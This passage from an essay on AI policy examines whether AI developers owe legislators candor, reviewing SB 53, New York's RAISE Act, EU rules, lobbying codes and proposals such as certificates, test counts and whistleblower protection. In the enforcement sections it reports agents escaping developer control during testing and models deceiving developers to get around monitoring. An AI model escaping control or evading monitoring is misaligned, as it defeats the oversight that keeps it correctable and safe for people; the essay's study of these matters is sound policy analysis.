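One-sided argument is easiest to defend in a published letter that interprets a bill, because anyone can compare the letter with the bill's text. Y Combinator claimed that SB 1047 could send developers to jail. After Wiener and a16z replied, legislators had a clearer account of the perjury clause than either side had first offered, without Y Combinator having to make Wiener's case for him.

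Even here, the defence covers only what a letter leaves out and does not excuse a false account of the bill. It is weaker if the letter arrives the night before a vote, when opponents have no time to answer. If the letter also includes a claim about the company's own tests, the company cannot treat that claim like its claims about the bill's wording, because opponents can check only the wording.

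A private briefing on unpublished tests fails the first two conditions. If Northmere shows the senator's staff a slide about the 200 refusals, nobody else in the room knows about the disguised requests, and no outside expert can look them up. The staff may well remember that Northmere opposes the bill, but they can't work out from suspicion alone what is missing, and the experiments on selective disclosure suggest they probably won't be suspicious enough.

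Northmere could fix the briefing and still argue its side. It could give all the results to an outside tester who promises to protect the dangerous details, and invite the senator to question the tester without Northmere present. It could then argue as hard as it liked that the 30 successes did not matter. The defence of partisan advocacy would apply again, because someone else could make the opposing case.

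Most hearings fall between the letter and the briefing. At the September 2026 hearing on rogue agents, METR's president could serve as an informed opponent because OpenAI had let outside investigators study the incident. That role was limited to the matters the investigators had been able to examine.

### The costs of volunteering bad news

The worry about chilling speech applies most strongly to a duty that covers everyone. Most people who write to a legislator have no secret test results, and a campaign group that argues from published research gives its opponents everything they need to reply. A duty to disclose only material facts that the speaker alone has would require very little of either. It would require more of Northmere, but Northmere already has the totals and could state them in a sentence.

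The power to ask questions is a weaker substitute for candor than it seems. The senator cannot ask about disguised requests without first suspecting that Northmere tested them, and usually cannot compel an answer without a committee. Even a subcommittee chairman who was already investigating OpenAI had to hold his hearing without Altman.

The defence's point about trust is a good reason for officials to stay sceptical, whatever duty developers owe, but it doesn't give Northmere a good reason to mislead them. A senator who believes companies should disclose their bad results can still check whether they have.

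Competition is a more serious problem. If Northmere alone admits to its failures, it may lose sales to a company whose model is worse. Disclosing them confidentially would reduce the risk, but the disclosure could still leak. Heath accepts that this kind of pressure may excuse bad conduct but denies that it can justify it. A developer that stays silent because its rivals do is therefore less to blame than one that stays silent while its rivals disclose their failures, but the senator is just as badly informed in both cases. Requiring every developer to report comparable results would remove most of the unfairness.

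### Advocates who present themselves as neutral experts

The defence of one-sided advocacy depends on officials knowing that they are listening to an advocate and discounting what they hear. A developer weakens that defence when it presents itself as a neutral authority on safety. If it offers to explain the science, with no position on any bill, it encourages officials to stop discounting what it says.

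In Heath's account of sport, good players compete fiercely until the whistle and then help an opponent off the ground. They keep their hostility within the game, and everyone can tell when the game has stopped. If Northmere calls a meeting with the senator's staff a "technical briefing", it is telling them that it has stopped arguing for its side. It cannot later defend leaving out a result by saying that it was still acting as an advocate.

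The same applies to groups that want stricter rules, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose lobbyist valued educational sessions because they build trust. That trust may be well deserved, but a group that earns it by teaching should not present only the most frightening experiments.

Speakers can also appear neutral by playing down their interests. Altman's answer to Kennedy about equity and Anthropic's silence about its commercial interest in SB 1047 both made it harder to judge how partisan the speaker was, although neither shows that the advice was insincere.

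A disclaimer only partly solves the problem. If Northmere opens a briefing by saying that it opposes the bill, then mentions only the 200 refusals, the senator's staff know who is speaking but still cannot judge the tests. Northmere could be more open by saying, "We are here to argue against the bill, and we will not discuss our unpublished tests," but it could not then cite the 200 refusals.

A developer can be both an expert and an advocate in one meeting if it keeps the two roles separate. Northmere could first present all its relevant results, including the bad ones, and then explain why it thinks the bill is a mistake. Its argument could be entirely one-sided, because the staff would already have the results they needed to challenge it.

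## Rules that would enforce candor from AI developers

If Northmere called a meeting with the senator's staff a technical briefing and left out the 30 successes, it would probably break no federal law. Several state and European rules are stricter, but each applies only to certain subjects, speakers or officials.

### Statements about catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 (2025) prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million, also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law has been in force since January 2026. It isn't limited to any audience or channel, so as worded it covers testimony, letters and private briefings as well as blog posts.

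The ban covers misleading statements, so a half-truth can break it, but silence cannot. The law excuses a statement made in good faith only if it was also reasonable under the circumstances. If Northmere's chief executive had never asked the testing team for its results, honest ignorance might not be an excuse under this law, though it would more readily be one under Section 1001.

The ban covers far fewer subjects than section 1001, however. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. Northmere tested whether its model would help a human intruder, so the 30 successes probably fall outside the definition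 unless the intruder left the attack to the model. If they do fall outside it, Northmere could mislead the senator about them without breaking SB 53.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it, and only large developers have to pay. Under the act, a smaller frontier developer is therefore subject to the ban but faces no penalty, and a misled legislator cannot sue. An analysis by a California State Assembly committee shows that late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception.

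A developer accused of misleading a legislative committee would have other defences. California law generally protects statements made in legislative proceedings from civil claims, and the developer could also invoke its right to petition. The state could reply that legislators passed a specific ban with no exception for their own hearings.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. According to the National Law Review, the act as first signed barred developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements "or omissions", but only in documents produced under the act. It would have covered an omission from a safety report but not one from testimony. Governor Hochul signed an amendment in March 2026 that brought the act much closer to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency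 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists a ban on false or misleading statements among the duties of every frontier developer. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with New York's and California's.

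The EU's AI Act is stricter about omissions. Article 101 lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models for deliberately or negligently giving "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" answers to its formal requests for information. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If Northmere had a turnover of €10 billion, it could be fined up to €300 million for leaving the 30 successes out of a reply. But the Commission has had this power only since August 2026, and Article 101 does not cover an unsolicited letter from a developer to a member of the European Parliament.

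### Enforcement in 2026

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework when it released a new coding model, which OpenAI denied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group argued that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) only that it was committed to enforcing state law. SB 53 lets each developer write its own framework, and a vague framework makes it harder to prove that the developer misdescribed its compliance.

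The Hugging Face attack put much more pressure on OpenAI. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena in August. Fifteen states jointly demanded that the company be more open, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California served its own subpoena at the end of September, which the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described as part of a formal investigation.

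California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control when it had ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. The complaint also says OpenAI "recently admitted" to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

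If the two figures count the same kind of event, anyone who relied on the public one was badly misinformed. OpenAI may have used a broader definition for investigators or found more incidents as its search went on. In August, Representative Casar had asked for an approximate count of one type of escape and got a footnote without a number. The attorney general, who had subpoenaed the company, got a total, but the complaint accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents and of answering the subpoenas with published material, blog posts and redacted messages.

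OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and had engaged constructively with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

The state sued under its Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. The first prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and carries a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted every misled customer as a separate violation, the total penalty could far exceed SB 53's maximum for a single statement. But the suit mainly concerns what OpenAI told customers and the public, so the court may never decide whether SB 53 applies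 to statements to legislators.

SB 53 also would not clearly have applied to the attack itself. A developer must report a loss of control to the state within 15 days if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack caused neither. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also trigger the duty, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could dispute whether OpenAI's cybersecurity tests were designed to provoke such deception.

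### Rules for lobbyists

California's lobbying law has a much broader clause on deception, which isn't limited to AI or catastrophes. Section 86205 of the state's Government Code prohibits a lobbyist or lobbying firm from deceiving or trying to deceive a state official about any material fact relevant to a pending or proposed bill or regulation. Because it forbids deception, not just false statements, it should also cover deliberate half-truths.

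The rule's weakness is that it applies only to people who lobby for a living. It would cover Northmere's full-time representative in Sacramento, but usually not a chief executive who testifies once a year or an engineer who writes a technical letter. The state's Fair Political Practices Commission can fine a violator up to $5,000, and a knowing or willful violation is a misdemeanor. The commission's lobbying cases mostly concern late or missing paperwork, which is far easier to prove than intent to deceive. Federal lobbying law has no equivalent clause.

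Companies that lobby the EU's institutions generally have to join its Transparency Register and accept a code of conduct. The code bars them from obtaining decisions dishonestly and requires them to keep their registered information accurate and complete. It covers letters and private meetings, but does not specify whether omitting an adverse fact is dishonest. A company that breaks the code can lose its registration, and with it access to commissioners and senior officials. The EU could investigate a case like OpenAI's account, at a March 2023 meeting, of how models refuse dangerous requests, but only if someone complained. The public learned of that meeting through a journalist's request for documents.

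Britain is considering a much stronger duty of candor for inquests, inquiries and investigations. The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, or Hillsborough Law, is named after a 1989 stadium disaster that killed 97 football fans, after which the police covered up their own mistakes. It would require public officials to tell the truth about such tragedies even if it harms their reputations. The House of Commons passed it on 14 July 2026, and Lawless (2026), in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, expected the House of Lords to approve it within weeks. It was still a bill on 29 October, when PoliticsHome published *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinised enough* (2026). The bill also covers some private bodies with public responsibilities, such as contractors, but it would not create a new duty for an AI developer lobbying a minister.

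| Rule | Status | Testimony? | Letters? | Omissions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Yes, on catastrophic risk | Yes, on catastrophic risk | Only if they make a statement misleading |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Probably, on similar subjects | Probably, on similar subjects | Probably as in California |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Fines possible since August 2026 | No | Only replies to formal requests | Yes, in those replies |
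| California's lobbying law | In force | Only by lobbyists | Only by lobbyists | Only if meant to deceive |
| EU Transparency Register code | In force | Yes, by registered organisations | Yes, by registered organisations | Unclear |
| UK duty of candour | Still a bill in late October 2026 | Only to inquests, inquiries and investigations | Only to inquests, inquiries and investigations | Yes, in those settings |

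### Voluntary standards

Some voluntary standards address gaps between what a company says in public and what it asks officials for. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, revised its recommendation on lobbying in 2024 and advises governments to encourage companies to lobby in line with their public commitments. The Global Standard on Responsible Climate Lobbying, which a group of investors launched in 2022, is more demanding. Under it, companies should lobby for policies consistent with limiting global warming to 1.5°C, publish a yearly review of their own lobbying and that of their trade associations, and act when an association works against that goal.

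AI has no established equivalent, partly because there is no agreed target to measure lobbying against. Two developers can both sincerely support safe AI and disagree about every bill. Each company's own safety framework would be a workable substitute. If Northmere promised outside testing in its framework but opposed a bill requiring such testing, it would have to explain why in its yearly review. The company could also disclose in the review how much it or its executives gave to groups like Leading the Future and Public First Action, and which of those groups' positions it rejects.

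Such a standard would have helped with several of the gaps in OpenAI's record, but it would do little about secret test results. Northmere could tell every audience that it opposes outside testing and publish a review each year that shows no violations, without mentioning the 30 successes.

### Oaths and certificates

A law that punishes omissions gives companies a reason to send officials everything. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls the result **information capture**, in which interested parties gain control of a decision by sending officials more material than they can process. She was writing about American agencies, which must respond to every significant comment on a proposed rule or risk losing in court. Companies therefore put every objection they can think of on the record in case they need it in a lawsuit, and they don't have to pay for the time others spend reading it. Groups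 with small staffs drop out because they can't keep up, so the agency hears mostly from the companies it regulates.

Requiring every witness to testify under oath would bring testimony on bills under the perjury statute and give officials almost nothing more to read. A committee should swear in all witnesses or none, because swearing in only an unpopular company's witnesses would look like an accusation. But as Bronston's case showed, an oath does little to stop witnesses from leaving things out.

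A committee could partly solve this by asking witnesses to sign a short certificate with their written statements, such as "After reasonable inquiry, we know of no test result that would make this statement misleading." Northmere's chief executive could not honestly sign this while citing only the 200 refusals. Signing it anyway would turn the omission into a false statement, and the law handles false statements much better than omissions. The phrase "after reasonable inquiry" would also stop a company from keeping its witness ignorant.

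a16z's objection to SB 1047's certificate applies here too. Nervous lawyers might attach every result the company has, which would be information capture on a small scale. The committee could limit the certificate to the statement's factual claims and cap any attachment at two pages. It would also have to accept "we cannot certify this" as an answer, because careful companies might otherwise stop offering facts.

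Witnesses could use a separate form to disclose direct and indirect financial interests in any company affected by the hearing. House committees already make outside witnesses disclose certain federal grants and contracts. The form would take a few minutes to fill out, and senators wouldn't have to word their questions exactly right to learn about those interests.

### A duty to correct

Under SB 53, a developer that learns more about an incident after reporting it "may file an amended report". Changing "may" to "must" would be a small improvement. A broader rule could require any company that gave an official a material factual answer to write to that official when it learns the answer was wrong or has become outdated. Lawyers who represent clients before legislatures already have a duty to correct false statements, so the companies' legal teams already know the idea.

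A duty to correct would burden free speech less than most alternatives, because a company that made no factual claims would have nothing to correct. It would also require little paperwork. A time limit would help prevent selective enforcement, since an official could check whether a correction arrived within, say, 15 days without judging anyone's motives. The company could send sensitive corrections confidentially.

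The duty should also have an end date. OpenAI should have told Senator Hawley in 2026 that it was testing advertisements, but making a company track every answer its staff have ever given would be unreasonable. The duty could last until Congress votes on the bill in question, or for three years if there is no vote.

### Test counts

SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, but it doesn't require them to say how many tests they ran. A rule could require any company that cites safety tests to an official to also state how many times it ran the tests and how many of those runs went badly. A senator could read these figures quickly, and they would be of little use to an attacker.

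Companies could still manipulate the number. If Northmere combined its 200 plain requests with its 100 disguised ones, it could report 30 failures in 300 attempts, or 10%. If it ran each plain request ten times, it could report 30 in 2,100, or about 1.4%. Neither figure would be false, but the model would still fail on 30% of disguised requests. The rule would have to require a separate count for each kind of test.

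Candor would also improve if developers registered their main tests with an independent body before running them. American law requires this for many clinical trials, so that a drug company cannot quietly drop a trial that fails. AI developers run far more tests than drug companies and often invent new ones halfway through testing, so registration would work best for the few tests they use to decide whether to release a model.

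The most likely legal challenge is the argument that the government cannot force companies to speak. In 1954 the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring paid lobbyists to disclose who pays them, but requiring companies to disclose test counts reaches further into what they know. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a separate California law on disclosing training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A law firm's article on Mondaq suggests that the federal government might attack the RAISE Act's disclosure rules as compelled speech.

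A count reveals much less than a dataset, so the trade-secret objection is weaker. The speech objection would also be weaker if releasing a powerful model triggered the duty, rather than lobbying. Northmere would then have to publish its counts whether or not it spoke to a senator, so nobody could say the state was putting a condition on the right to petition. SB 53's ban, by contrast, applies to what a company says about catastrophic risk. A cautious company can avoid it by saying as little as possible on the subject, which would leave officials worse informed.

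Someone must also be able to check the counts. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage and disclose risks while public bodies verify the companies' claims. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity. The report notes that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

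### Publishing private submissions

Legislatures could publish the slides, letters and draft amendments that companies give them in private. The Federal Communications Commission already requires something similar in many of its proceedings. A company that lobbies the commission's staff on a proposed rule must usually file a summary of the meeting within two business days, and rivals can then reply. A similar rule for Congress would let critics see Northmere's slide about the 200 refusals and ask what other requests the company had tried.

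The rule should cover only organisations that pay people to lobby, since private citizens should be able to write to a senator without having their letters published online. It would also produce a large volume of mostly uninteresting documents, and companies would make their most sensitive points by phone instead. A one-page summary of the factual claims made at each meeting would be more useful than the full file.

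Candor rules can accommodate security concerns. When developers redact documents they publish under SB 53, they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Britain's candour bill covers even the intelligence services, with a "secure process" for material that could harm national security, so AI developers could probably work under such a rule too.

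### Whistleblowers

Employees may be the only people outside a company's leadership who know that a letter is misleading. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain staff for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it.

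Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for the law's protections. The law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Northmere's testers would qualify, but the policy staff who drafted the letter to the senator probably wouldn't. Staff may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone with power inside the company. The law doesn't list state legislators, although the attorney general may pass reports on to them. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees too, but mainly when they report that someone has broken a law, and misleading a legislator often isn't illegal.

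Protecting anyone who tells a legislative committee about a material falsehood or half-truth would close this gap. It would restrict no one's speech, only a company's power to silence its staff. A disgruntled employee might exaggerate or leak details that help attackers, so the committee should receive reports in confidence and ask the company for its side. Whistleblowers also reduce information capture, because they can show the committee which page of a long submission matters.

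### The rules applied to three cases

The table shows how each rule would have applied to Altman's 2023 answer about equity, to OpenAI's requests for federal support and Altman's later denial about guarantees, and to OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 replies about their incidents. It assumes that each rule was in force at the time and covered the officials involved.

| Rule | Equity answer | Loan-guarantee letters and denial | 2026 incident replies |
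|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's ban | No, since it did not concern catastrophic risk | No, for the same reason | Possibly for misleading descriptions of safeguards, but not for unanswered questions |
| EU-style penalty for incomplete answers | Probably, if Kennedy's question had been a formal request | No, since the denial was not a reply to a request | Yes, if the companies had the missing facts |
| California's ban on deceptive lobbying | Only if Altman had counted as a lobbyist and meant to deceive | No, since the letters were open about what they sought and the denial was a public post | Only if a lobbyist wrote a reply and meant to deceive |
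| Voluntary standard on consistent lobbying | No | Yes, OpenAI would have had to square the denial with its requests for tax credits and loans | Not directly |
| Oath | Altman was already under oath | Would add little | Would deter false answers more than missing ones |
| Certificate against misleading omissions | Probably, if it covered spoken answers | Only if it applied to letters | Yes, for the claims the companies chose to make |
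| Form on financial interests | Yes, it would have listed the Y Combinator fund | No | No |
| Duty to correct | Yes, once Altman saw that Kennedy might have misunderstood | Only if it covered public posts | Yes, Anthropic would have had to write to Casar about the fourth incident |
| Counts of tests and incidents | No | No | Yes, OpenAI would have had to give a number or a minimum |
| Publication of submissions | No, since the hearing was public | Already worked, since critics found the October letter | Little, since Casar's office published OpenAI's reply |
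| Whistleblower protection | Of little use | Of little use | Yes, staff could have told Congress about warnings from before July |
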